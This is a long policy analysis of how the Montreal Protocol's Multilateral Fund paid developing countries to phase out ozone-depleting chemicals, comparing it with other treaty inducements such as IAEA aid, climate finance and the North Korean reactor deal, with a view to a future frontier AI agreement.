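# Why the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund delivered when other treaty inducements did not, and what a frontier AI agreement could copy

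## What the Fund promised and what it has paid

The Multilateral Fund is the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer countries pay into it, and it pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It opened on an interim basis in January 1991. The treaty's parties have since refilled it for successive three-year periods, most recently at Kigali in November 2026.

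Governments often promise money, technology or access to states that join a treaty, but many of these inducements arrive late, in part or never. The Fund is the usual counterexample. Drafters of an international agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, would have to decide what to offer states that do not build those systems, so it would help them to know how fully the Fund's donors kept their promise, and why.

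### The chemicals and the deadlines

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. Manufacturers valued them because they are non-toxic and react with almost nothing, but that inertness lets them survive until they reach the stratosphere. Stronger sunlight there breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up (Tieszen 2010, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*). The ozone layer, 15 to 30 kilometres up, screens out ultraviolet radiation that damages living cells. CFCs spread around the globe wherever they are released, so no country can protect the ozone above it by cutting only its own emissions.

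Scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The original text, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO 1990), set mild limits. Parties had until July 1998 to halve their CFC consumption from the 1986 level, after a first cut to 80 per cent of that level. Later meetings turned the halving into a full phase-out and kept adding chemicals. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, counted 96, including HCFCs, which industry had adopted as a less harmful substitute for CFCs. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

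The treaty gave developing countries later deadlines. Article 5 covers any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. The 1987 wording, on the *Article 5* page of the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, let such a country delay each step by ten years as long as it stayed under that limit. The amended text, in the Secretariat's current *Article 5*, counts the ten years from the schedule that the parties adopted in London in 1990. For CFCs the gap grew to fourteen years, because the industrialised countries then brought their own deadline forward to 1996 while the Article 5 deadline stayed at 2010. Article 5 countries must end HCFC use by 2030, apart from a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment. Most of them have had to hold HFC use at a baseline level since 2024 and must make a first cut of 10 per cent in 2029.

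The 1987 Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply, but made only a weak commitment to "facilitate" aid, credits and guarantees. China and India, the developing countries with the most CFC production to lose, were not satisfied and stayed out.

### The wording of the London promise

In London in June 1990, the parties rewrote Article 10 of the treaty to create a financial mechanism that includes the Fund. *Article 10*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, states that the mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries and that contributions to it "shall be additional to other financial transfers" to those countries. The parties have since amended the article to cover newer chemicals, including HFCs, but both requirements remain.

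Each adjective narrows or widens the promise. An incremental cost is what a firm or country spends because of the treaty beyond what it would have spent anyway, so a refrigerator maker can claim the cost of switching from CFCs but not the cost of the factory itself. "All" sounds open-ended, but "agreed" limits what donors owe to costs that the parties have jointly recognised. The article left the parties to settle an "indicative list" of cost categories. An earlier working-group draft, kept by the Ozone Secretariat, said "the list"; the looser final wording left room for other categories. An Executive Committee of seven members from donor countries and seven from Article 5 countries governs the Fund. The Committee later paid to build up government ozone offices, a category that Kelly notes was missing from the parties' first list.

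"Additional" is the hardest word to check. It means new money rather than existing aid under a new label, but Article 10 sets no baseline of existing aid. The payment clause is firmer because it bases contributions from parties outside Article 5 on the United Nations scale of assessments, the formula by which states divide the UN's own budget. Under many other promises, donors choose their own figure. The Fund distributes the money as grants or on concessional terms.

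The amended Article 5 also gives recipients a lawful excuse if donors default. Under it, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" in Article 10. A country that has taken every practicable step and still cannot comply because the money or technology fell short may notify the Secretariat. The parties may not then use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against it until they have met and decided what to do.

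### The replenishments

The parties first planned an interim fund of $160 million for 1991–1993 but, according to Kelly, committed $240 million in return for Chinese and Indian ratification. Each later replenishment has combined new contributions with carry-over, the money left from an earlier period. For 2021–2023, IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) gives a budget of $540 million, including $475 million in new contributions. The figures for 2024–2026 come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, and those for 2027–2029 from its summary of the Kigali meeting. Amounts in the table are in millions of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

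| Period | Total budget | New contributions | Carry-over, interest and other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 (interim) | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 1994–1996 to 2018–2020 (nine periods) | – | about 4,000 in all, or 450 a period | – |
| 2021–2023 | 540 | 475 | 65 |
| 2024–2026 | 965 | 525.6 | 439.4 |
| 2027–2029 | 695 | 360 | 335 |

The row for 1994 to 2020 combines nine replenishments. Its figure is approximate because it is the Fund's total pledges to the end of 2025 minus the pledges for the other periods up to that date.

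Only new contributions can be meaningfully added across periods, because carried-over money was already counted in an earlier budget. The total budget and new contributions differed widely in 2024–2026. The $965 million budget is the largest of the recent ones, but $428.7 million of it was to come from contributions still due for 2021–2023 and from other sources, and $10.7 million from interest. Part of the $428.7 million was older, because the parties had agreed to hold back $246 million due in 2018–2020 for use after 2023. The total budget can therefore rise while donors pay much the same as before.

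It can also hide a fall in new money, which for 2027–2029 is almost a third below the 2024–2026 level and about a fifth below the 1994–2020 average, even before inflation. The cut may mean that donors are tiring or that the Fund holds more than it can spend, and the $335 million of carry-over makes the second at least part of the reason. The pandemic also delayed the replenishment talks for 2021–2023 until July 2022, halfway through the period. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on replenishments of the Multilateral Fund, budgets and contributions* lists an interim budget and an updated one that bridged the gap.

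The purpose of the money has also changed. In its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimated the cost of phasing out HCFCs and reducing HFCs, along with items such as energy efficiency and atmospheric monitoring.

### Three meanings of "delivered"

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts pledges from 1991 to 2025 at $5.14 billion, approvals at $4.49 billion and disbursements at $3.90 billion. The $4.5 billion in grants that the Fund advertises is the amount approved, not the amount disbursed. By June 2026 the Executive Committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86 per cent of them were complete. Calling the Fund a success may mean that donors paid, that the money reached projects, or that recipients met their obligations, and the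 evidence differs for each.

The Fund's totals do not list receipts from donors, so they give only a minimum for the share of pledges paid. The Fund cannot disburse money it never received, so donors have paid at least about 76 per cent of what they pledged, less a little for interest that the Fund earned. The true share is higher, since the Fund also holds unspent money. Donors have not always paid on time. In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano (2003) report that in December 1994 the Executive Committee was nearly $10 million short for projects that already qualified, because contributions from industrialised countries and the former communist economies were arriving late. Some experts on the Protocol suspected that donors had made less effort to pay once developing countries had ratified. The decision for 2024–2026 still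 included a call for timely payment.

By the end of 2025, the Fund had disbursed 87 per cent of the money its Executive Committee had approved. The remaining $590 million or so is not necessarily a sign of failure, because the Fund pays for many phase-out plans in yearly instalments and about one project in seven is still under way.

Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told the Kigali meeting that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure covers the whole world, including donor countries. For Article 5 countries alone, the Fund reports a complete phase-out of CFCs, halons, methyl bromide (a pesticide) and two industrial solvents, with HCFCs to follow by 2030. Most Article 5 countries do not face their first HFC cut until 2029, so the compliance record covers almost entirely ozone-depleting chemicals.

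### How much of the phase-out the money caused

Recipients of the Fund's money met their deadlines, but the money was not their only reason to comply. They also faced trade restrictions, growing foreign markets for CFC-free goods and the prospect of cheaper substitutes, and some would have switched without a grant.

The Fund's statistics do not separate these influences. The Fund reports that 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption have ended since 1991. An ODP tonne is a tonne weighted by its harm to ozone relative to CFC-11, a common CFC. Such totals start from projects, so if the Fund pays a foam plant to stop using 50 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, those 50 tonnes count whether or not the owners had already planned to switch.

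The Fund puts the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent at $0.07, and the emissions that Article 5 countries avoided between 1995 and 2021 at 51.1 billion tonnes. Multiplying the two gives about $3.6 billion, nearly as much as the Fund has ever disbursed. The $0.07 figure therefore seems to hold only if the Fund deserves all the credit for the avoided emissions, and national laws and trade controls deserve none.

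There has been little independent evaluation of this point. Kelly found that the Fund had no formal programme-wide monitoring until 1997 and had undergone only one comprehensive external evaluation, by the Danish firm COWIconsult in 1995. COWIconsult found no significant difference in cost-effectiveness between the World Bank's projects and those of two UN agencies. That result helps managers decide who should spend the money, but it does not show what would have happened without the Fund. Kelly also reports that stakeholders thought the Protocol would have fallen behind without the World Bank's help, but they were not neutral judges.

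The best evidence is a study of China. By July 2009, according to Tieszen, China had received $851 million, a third of all the Fund's money, and accounted for 59 per cent of the tonnage that the Executive Committee had approved for phase-out among the larger recipients. Zhao and Ortolano interviewed Chinese officials and concluded that the Fund was the "dominant incentive" for China to ratify and comply. Several details support this conclusion. Most of China's producers of ozone-depleting chemicals were newly established, and officials dreaded closing them. Chinese ministries had agreed that China would not sign until the treaty contained financial and technical help. In 1996 the government said it would meet its obligations provided "sufficient funds" arrived, though a government bargaining for more money has good reason to say so.

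Zhao and Ortolano also point to other motives. China wanted to look like a responsible power, and its environmental agency stood to gain authority. The ministry in charge of refrigerator factories favoured ratification because, if China stayed out, treaty members would refuse to import its refrigerators if they contained CFCs.

China missed the voluntary targets it had set itself for 1996, even though money was already on offer. From 1998, the government took grants for the halon sector in yearly payments that depended on meeting yearly targets, and China went on to meet the treaty's 1999 freeze on CFCs. Grants with conditions seem to have worked better than grants alone, but the government was strengthening its regulations in the same years, and Kelly attributes China's progress to regulations, pricing policies and penalties. The Fund may have persuaded the government to regulate, and the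 regulations may then have produced most of the progress.

China could not get further money from the Fund for methyl bromide demonstration projects unless it ratified the amendment that controlled the pesticide. It still had not ratified when Zhao and Ortolano wrote, more than a decade after the amendment. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected that nobody had proved the alternatives on Chinese farms. The government, the Fund and the rule tying grants to ratification were the same as for CFCs, but the offer failed for methyl bromide, where officials doubted that a substitute existed.

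Tieszen calls the Protocol's triumphs "inseparable" from the Fund, but he draws on Kelly and on Zhao and Ortolano for much of the history, so his judgment adds little independent support. Judging by the evidence, China probably would not have joined when it did without the money. The evidence gives no basis for estimating how many tonnes of the phase-out the Fund caused, and the Fund's own totals are best read as the phase-out it helped pay for.

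### Six explanations

At least six things may explain why donors kept paying and why the money was useful. The Fund's administration may have earned their trust, with a small specialist staff that checked each request against fixed cost rules. The voting rule may have mattered more, because a contested decision needs a majority among donors and another among Article 5 countries, so neither side can overrule the other. Contributions were small. Even in 2024–2026 they came to $175 million a year, split among some 49 countries. Substitutes for CFCs were available, or soon would be, at a cost firms could afford. The United States government and American chemical companies backed the treaty, which may have secured the largest contributor. Donors also benefited, because the countries they paid could otherwise have undone the donors' own cuts by producing more CFCs.

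## Other inducement promises, and how to test an explanation against them

All six conditions held for the Fund, at least in part, so nobody can tell from its history alone which of them mattered. Comparing the Fund with other inducements helps, especially with those that donors delivered late or abandoned. The cases below concern nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change. In each, richer or stronger states offered something to states whose cooperation they wanted.

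### Peaceful nuclear assistance

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promise never to acquire them. In return, Article IV commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The article sets no amount or deadline and does not oblige any particular party to pay.

Much of the help that developing countries receive comes through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites. Its technical cooperation programme trains staff and supplies experts and equipment. Most of the programme's money comes from a fund of voluntary contributions. Members set a target for the fund each year, and each country has a suggested share. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), members paid €91.2 million in 2024 against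 a target of €96 million, or 95 per cent. The share paid never fell below 92 per cent between 2015 and 2024. Fifty of the 177 members paid nothing in 2024, but only Spain among them had a large suggested share. The United States, whose suggested share was a quarter of the target, paid 98.6 per cent of it.

By this measure the IAEA's fund compares well with the Multilateral Fund, whose donors have paid at least three-quarters of their pledges. The IAEA told its members that the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, mainly in health and nutrition.

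Developing countries have still complained about Article IV for decades. Many object to nuclear suppliers' export controls, which can block or delay sales of the technology that the article seems to promise. The payment figures do not settle that complaint, because the target reflects what members are willing to give, and nobody has set a figure for what the "fullest possible exchange" would cost. The programme is also a weak reward for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it is open to IAEA members, and India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but never signed the treaty.

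### The climate promises

In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut their emissions and adapt to climate change. They first reached the figure in 2022, two years late. The OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024) puts the 2022 total at $115.9 billion, up from about $90 billion in 2021. Governments had extended the goal to 2025, and the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has kept this tally since 2015 at the request of donor countries.

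Whether donors kept the promise depends on how "mobilise" is read. The total for 2024 includes $30.5 billion of private investment that public money helped to attract. Much of the rest must be repaid, because loans made up 73 per cent of public climate finance in 2023 and 67 per cent in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). Support for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024, even as the total grew.

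These details help explain why the two sides still disagree about the facts. In November 2026, after the COP31 climate summit in Türkiye, Rwanda's lead climate negotiator, Faustin Munyazikwiye, argued that developed countries had yet to fulfil their earlier finance commitments, allAfrica reported. But the OECD had by then found that they had exceeded the goal for three years running. Governments had already agreed a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and the summit ended without a framework for raising the money.

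Donors spend the climate money through their own aid agencies, development banks and a number of international funds, rather than through a single institution. The Green Climate Fund is the UN's largest such fund. The United States pledged it $3 billion under Barack Obama in 2014 and another $3 billion under Joe Biden in 2023, but paid $2 billion in all. In a note dated 27 January 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the UN that the United States was cancelling whatever it still owed, according to Velyka's *Trump withdraws $4 billion that the US promised to contribute*.

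In 2025 the US became the first country to cancel a pledge to the Green Climate Fund, according to e-mc2.gr's *After US cuts cash, Green Climate Fund head urges others to step up*. The article attributes much of the shortfall in US payments to Congress, which has to approve the contributions. Republicans controlled all or part of Congress after both US pledges. The first Trump administration did not cancel the unpaid money, so it still counted as a commitment until 2025.

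### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme. In return, the United States agreed to provide two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003, and to supply fuel oil until the first was running. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to provide the reactors and the oil.

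KEDO delivered most of the oil. Its *Annual Report 2002* (2002) gives the schedule as 150,000 tonnes in the first year and 500,000 tonnes in each later year, or 3.15 million tonnes by October 2001. By the end of that year KEDO had delivered about 3.10 million tonnes, 98 per cent of the total, and it shipped the remaining 46,000 tonnes in February 2002. Deliveries were often late because KEDO was short of cash. In 2001 it had $106.9 million in oil bills and $72.6 million in contributions, and it covered the gap with bank loans and contributions due the following year. The United States paid $403.7 million through KEDO between 1995 and 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2012), and most of it went on oil. Administrations had to secure the money every year, which the Congressional Research Service (2002) listed among the policy problems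 the agreement had caused.

The reactors fared much worse. South Korea was to pay 70 per cent of the cost and Japan $1 billion, but several hundred million dollars had no donor, according to the Arms Control Association. Both main donors froze their contributions after North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998. KEDO did not pour the first reactor concrete until August 2002, as NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site* records, and by then estimates put completion well beyond 2010. That month North Korea complained publicly that the United States was far from meeting the 2003 date.

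The agreement collapsed a few months later. The United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, KEDO halted the oil, and North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in late 2003, when the $4.6 billion project was about 30 per cent finished, according to PBS (2003). It ended the project in May 2006 with the work 34.5 per cent complete.

KEDO blamed the project's end on North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps that the supply contract required. Brookings (2006) describes an American government that was trying to end the project, and quotes a State Department spokesman who saw "no future" for it in January 2004. Both accounts of the ending may be right, but neither explains why the reactors were at least seven years behind schedule before the uranium dispute began.

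A smaller promise to the same country did better. In 2007 the United States offered North Korea more oil for freezing and disabling its plutonium plants, and by December 2008 it had shipped all 200,000 tonnes it had promised.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet arsenal

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons. Its Article X repeats the nuclear treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange", in this case for peaceful uses of biology, but sets no sum or deadline and has no fund. The convention has never had an agency like the IAEA, only a small support unit in Geneva since the 2000s. Governments help one another's laboratories and health services, mostly through their own programmes, but they have no agreed way to decide how much of this help counts towards Article X. A donor can therefore cite any vaccine project as fulfilment, while a developing country can cite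 any refused export licence as a breach. In 2022, almost half a century after the convention took effect, the parties agreed to develop a mechanism for cooperation and assistance.

American help with the former Soviet arsenal is the clearest success outside the ozone treaty. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and it offered similar sums in the next few years. The Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the two senators who proposed it, supplied secure transport and storage for warheads and later paid contractors to dismantle missiles, silos, bombers and submarines. Although spending was slow at first, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent all the Soviet warheads they had inherited to Russia by the end of 1996 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear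 weapons. Money was only part of the offer, since Ukraine also obtained security assurances and fuel for its power reactors.

The programme had none of the Fund's institutions. There was no joint board, and recipients had no vote. American officials chose the projects, Congress approved the money each year, and agreements between the United States and each recipient set the terms. The work in Russia continued for about twenty years, until the Russian government declined to renew its agreement. Donors can therefore deliver an inducement without sharing control of it, though joint governance may still help in other cases.

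### Three conditions for an explanation

A factor explains the Fund's delivery only if it was present in the Fund, it was absent or weaker where promises failed, and there is a mechanism by which it led donors to pay.

The second condition removes factors that successes and failures share. The third guards against coincidence. For example, the Fund's staff work in Canada, and none of the other bodies described above had its headquarters there. Location therefore meets the first two conditions, but nobody could show how it affected a donor's decision to pay. Evidence of a real mechanism might be a budget debate in which legislators gave the factor as their reason, or a payment that stopped when the factor disappeared.

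One explanation for the Fund's success is its administration. Donors may have kept paying because checks by its staff assured them that recipients would not waste the money. The Fund did have such a staff, so this explanation meets the test's first condition.

The second condition does not. KEDO had 48 staff in seven divisions and published audited accounts. It even installed flow meters in North Korean power plants to check that the oil was used for heating and electricity. The Green Climate Fund has its own secretariat too. Both lost major donors despite having the kind of administration that is supposed to keep donors paying.

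The two North Korean promises allow a closer comparison because KEDO handled both. By the end of 2001 it had delivered nearly all the oil due, but the reactor site was still only an excavation. The quality of KEDO's staff cannot explain that difference. The promises also differed in cost, in who paid and in how long donors had to keep paying. The oil cost about $91 million in 2001, and the United States paid for most of it. The reactors required billions, mainly from South Korea and Japan, over a decade or more.

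The third condition also fails, at least for these cases. South Korea and Japan stopped paying to protest a missile test, and American contributions to the Green Climate Fund stalled in Congress. A better secretariat seems unlikely to have changed either outcome.

A narrower version of the explanation is still plausible. Good administration may determine what happens to money after donors have paid it, including how quickly it reaches a factory and whether the factory then stops using CFCs. It may also have reassured the Fund's donors, although competent staff were not enough to keep donors paying for other promises.

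### The cases compared

The table applies the six explanations to every case. Two column headings are broader here than they were for the Fund. "Affordable technology" means that the necessary goods already existed at a price somebody could pay, since only the ozone treaty involved substitute chemicals. "Recipients share control" means that recipients had some formal say over the money, whatever the voting rule. The entries are judgments, and a question mark means that the evidence is limited or could support another answer.

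| Promise | Kept? | Specialist staff | Recipients share control | Small bill | Affordable technology | Steady US support | Direct gain for donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, then yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear assistance through the IAEA | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Partly? |
| $100 billion climate goal | Two years late, content disputed | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
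| US pledge to the Green Climate Fund | One third paid | Yes | Yes | No? | Partly | No | Partly? |
| Oil for North Korea | Until 2002, often late | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes | No? | Yes |
| Reactors for North Korea | About a third built | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes? |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article X | Disputed | No | No | No sum set | ? | No? | ? |
| Post-Soviet weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

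Of the possible explanations, the size of the bill fits the outcomes best. Donors paid the smaller bills almost in full and fell short on the larger ones. The United States pledged a total of $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, more than all donors together have pledged to the Multilateral Fund since 1991.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, however. The United States offered about $400 million a year to deal with Soviet weapons, more than the Fund's 2024–2026 budget, which averages about $320 million a year including carry-over. Those weapons could have reached American cities, whereas the benefits of the climate money that Congress held back would have been spread over the whole world. The rows for weapons and climate money also differ in American support and donors' gain, and the weapons money was small only relative to the American defence budget.

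The column for donors' gain also includes an awkward case. The United States, Japan and South Korea all stood to gain from a North Korea without nuclear weapons, yet they did not finish the reactors. Their gain depended on North Korea keeping its side of the agreement, which they came to doubt. A donor may need both a benefit and a way to check that it is getting it.

### Limits of the comparison

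Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only eight rows, and many of the combinations that would settle an argument never occurred. For example, no row shows a very expensive promise with steady American support, so the table cannot separate the effect of cost from that of American politics.

The factors also tend to occur together. The $100 billion climate goal lacked nearly everything the Fund had, so its late delivery fits almost every explanation equally well. Pairs of cases that differ in only a few respects are more useful, so comparing the oil and the reactors promised to North Korea is more informative than looking at the climate goal. The United States was also a donor or a leading party in every case, so some patterns that seem to be about treaties may instead be due to how Congress behaves.

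Some factors may be results of the treaty as well as causes of its success. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls it a mistake to think that substitutes for CFCs were readily available when governments negotiated the treaty. The American manufacturer DuPont had stopped looking for them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits had become likely. Substitutes were on sale for some uses by 1988. The Fund's entry for affordable technology therefore depends on the date, and it improved partly because companies expected regulation.

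DeSombre also argues that ozone was an unusually easy problem in some ways. Scientists settled the main uncertainties relatively quickly, the chemicals had a limited range of uses, and the firms that made them could profit from replacing them. These advantages affect several of the six factors, and the other cases had few of them, so the Fund's design may explain less of its success than the table suggests.

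"Kept" does not mean the same thing in every row. If it means the share of a named sum that donors provided, the Fund hardly stands out. Donors had met about 90 per cent of the climate goal in 2021, a year after its deadline, the IAEA's members paid 95 per cent of their 2024 target, and KEDO delivered 98 per cent of the oil due by late 2001. But these sums are not directly comparable, because the climate total counts loans as donors report them, the IAEA's members choose their own target, and the Fund gives grants for costs that a treaty obliges donors to meet. If success instead means that recipients did what donors wanted, the Fund and the post-Soviet programme come out well ahead, and the North Korean oil counts as a failure despite the deliveries.

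North Korea raises a further difficulty, because donors may stop paying for good reason. An inducement is supposed to end if the recipient breaks its promise, and a donor that keeps paying regardless loses its leverage. The halt to the oil in 2002 may have been a condition working as intended, but the reactors had been late for years before anyone invoked a condition. The Green Climate Fund is a simpler case, since the United States did not accuse recipients of breaking any agreement when it cancelled its pledge.

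## How a request became money: the Secretariat, the Executive Committee and the cost rules

Competent staff may have determined what the Multilateral Fund's money achieved once it arrived, though they were not enough to keep donors paying for other promises. A Thai refrigerator maker's request for a grant went through its own government, an international agency, a team of reviewers and a committee of fourteen countries, each of which could cut the sum or send the request back.

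### From the factory to Montreal

The process starts in the national ozone office, a small government unit that the Fund pays for in each recipient country. The office helps run licences and quotas for controlled chemicals, reports national figures and tracks projects. Kelly cites a 2001 survey in which offices in Latin America and Africa had, on average, no more than two permanent staff.

A country normally had to write a country programme before it could ask for money to convert factories. The programme set out who made and used the chemicals, which laws applied, when use would end and which projects needed money. The Fund had approved 108 programmes by May 1997 for a little over $7 million, or roughly $65,000 each, according to *International Environment* (1997), testimony to a House subcommittee by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

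The government then chooses an implementing agency. UNDP, UNIDO and the World Bank handle most factory conversions, while UNEP concentrates on training and public information. Donors can also spend up to 20 per cent of what they owe on projects they run themselves. The agency works out what the factory would have to change and writes the proposal, often with a separate preparation grant.

The proposal goes next to the Fund Secretariat. Birmpili, its head at the time, explained in *Funding for Good* (2023) that the Secretariat deals with the agencies, not with governments. Its staff check each item against the Executive Committee's guidelines and past decisions, and often reduce the amount because many of the costs are unrelated to the treaty. By the end of 2004, agencies had asked for $3.21 billion and the Committee had approved $1.97 billion, nearly 39 per cent less. The gap probably overstates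 the savings, since an agency that expects a cut has a reason to ask for more.

The Executive Committee, which now meets twice a year, makes the decision. It has a voting rule but has always decided by consensus. A country cannot speak for its own project at the meetings, so the agency does. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Committee approved 149 projects and activities, worth $111.3 million, for 93 countries and two wider programmes.

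UNEP, as the Fund's treasurer, then transfers the money to the agency. UNDP and UNIDO mostly buy the equipment centrally. The World Bank usually works through a bank or similar institution in the recipient country, which receives a small advance and gets more after documenting its payments to firms.

After a project ends, the agency has twelve months to return any money left over. When Chile auctioned grants to firms, for example, almost half of the $2 million for the second round went back to the Fund. The Committee also scores the agencies every year against the targets in their business plans. The Multilateral Fund's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the 2012 Business Plans* (2013) used nine indicators. In 1998, the Committee cut the shares of the next year's money going to UNDP, the World Bank and UNIDO by one, two and three percentage points because all three had missed targets.

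### How the Fund calculates an incremental cost

The calculation of incremental cost aims to leave a factory owner no richer and no poorer for having switched to permitted chemicals.

The Fund covers two kinds of extra cost. Capital costs are one-off expenses such as new machines, safety equipment, trials and training. Operating costs recur, because a substitute refrigerant or redesigned compressor may cost more than the old one, and the Fund covers the difference only for a limited period. It deducts any savings from the claim. That rule excluded most projects to replace the large chillers that cool big buildings, because a new chiller uses less electricity and so saves the owner money.

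Several rules then reduce the sum. The Fund does not pay for extra capacity or for improvements the owner would have wanted anyway. If a company from a donor country owns part of the factory, the grant falls by that share. The Committee also reduced grants to firms that exported much of their output to donor countries, and it refused to pay for converting production lines installed after July 1995. Without that cut-off, an investor could have built a CFC factory and then claimed money for converting it.

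In 1995 the Committee added a cost ceiling for each industry, in dollars per kilogram of annual use that a project would end. The ceiling was $13.76 for domestic refrigerators and $15.21 for commercial refrigeration. These ceilings limited the price without fixing it, so World Bank staff went too far when they told Kelly that the ceilings made similar projects always cost the Fund the same whichever agency ran them.

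To see how the calculation works, suppose a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, both as the refrigerant and to blow the insulating foam, and a company from a donor country owns a quarter of it.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, trials and training in the request | $1,500,000 |
| Less equipment that would enlarge the factory | –$400,000 |
| Plus higher running costs for the permitted period | +$100,000 |
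| Eligible incremental cost | $1,200,000 |
| Cost per kilogram (100,000 kg a year) | $12.00, under the $13.76 ceiling |
| Less the 25 per cent foreign share | –$300,000 |
| Grant | $900,000 |

The ceiling matters more for small factories. If a locally owned factory had the same eligible cost but used only 70 tonnes, it could receive at most $963,200, and the owner would have to pay the other $236,800.

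The Committee set the price differently in its largest agreement of the 1990s, which was with China. China had become the world's biggest CFC producer after the industrialised countries stopped making CFCs in 1996. The Committee agreed to pay it $150 million over eleven years to close all its CFC plants and end 45,000 tonnes of production, or $3.33 a kilogram. India accepted $82 million for a little over 22,000 tonnes, or about $3.70 a kilogram. GAO's figures for all the projects the Committee had approved by May 1997 work out at about $6.80 a kilogram.

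Closing a chemical plant was cheaper per kilogram because the grant did not cover re-equipping the factories that bought the gas, which needed their own grants. The Fund could thus pay twice for the same kilogram of CFC, once to end its production and again to end its use. The Fund's published phase-out total adds production to consumption, so it overstates how much chemical the projects kept out of use.

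### Paying for national results

For most of its first decade the Fund paid mainly for projects at individual factories, but the treaty limits the consumption of a whole country, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A government could collect grants for dozens of factories and still miss its limit if other firms expanded. Kelly reports that the project-by-project approach did little to persuade governments to cut national consumption. The approach also suited large firms, because a Secretariat reviewer could check one big refrigerator plant in detail, but nobody could estimate costs for thousands of repair shops one at a time.

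The agencies had already begun to group small firms into "umbrella" projects, with an average cost ceiling for the group. In March 2001, with the first binding limits for developing countries in force, the Committee made national and industry-wide plans its normal method. A government signs an agreement that sets a consumption target for each year, a total sum and a schedule of instalments. An independent verifier checks the country's consumption, usually from production records, import licences and customs data. The Committee releases the next instalment if the country has met its target, and can suspend or reduce the grant if it has not. By June 2005 the Committee had signed 71 such agreements with 47 countries.

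This change moved much of the risk to the government. The Fund had previously paid for a machine and hoped that the country's use would fall. Now the government could spend the money much as it liked within the plan, but had to show the result before it received more. Governments could also choose an agency on merit, because the agencies no longer had fixed shares, which had given the World Bank 45 per cent of the money for factory projects.

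The Fund gave up some control in exchange. Kelly notes that national agreements make it harder to monitor and report on individual projects. Verification also relies heavily on paperwork, which smugglers and illegal producers of CFCs do not file. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the Fund had paid to end production. In July 2026 the Committee approved $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional atmospheric monitoring, which can detect unreported emissions.

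Countries still receive money this way to cut HCFCs and HFCs. According to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), Egypt's first plan under the Kigali Amendment commits it to cutting HFCs by 15 per cent by 2029, while the treaty requires 10 per cent.

### Delays, fees and other criticisms

The oldest complaint against the Fund is that it was slow. The World Bank took a year to prepare and review its first ozone project, which was worth only $500,000. By the end of 1996 the Committee had approved $485 million for 1,537 projects, but the agencies had disbursed only 41 per cent of the money and completed 45 per cent of the projects. By then projects had ended the use of about 20,500 tonnes a year, against the almost 84,000 tonnes expected from everything the Committee had approved by May 1997. GAO's reasons for the delays included recipients trying to renegotiate after approval and firms needing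 more time to find their own share of the finance.

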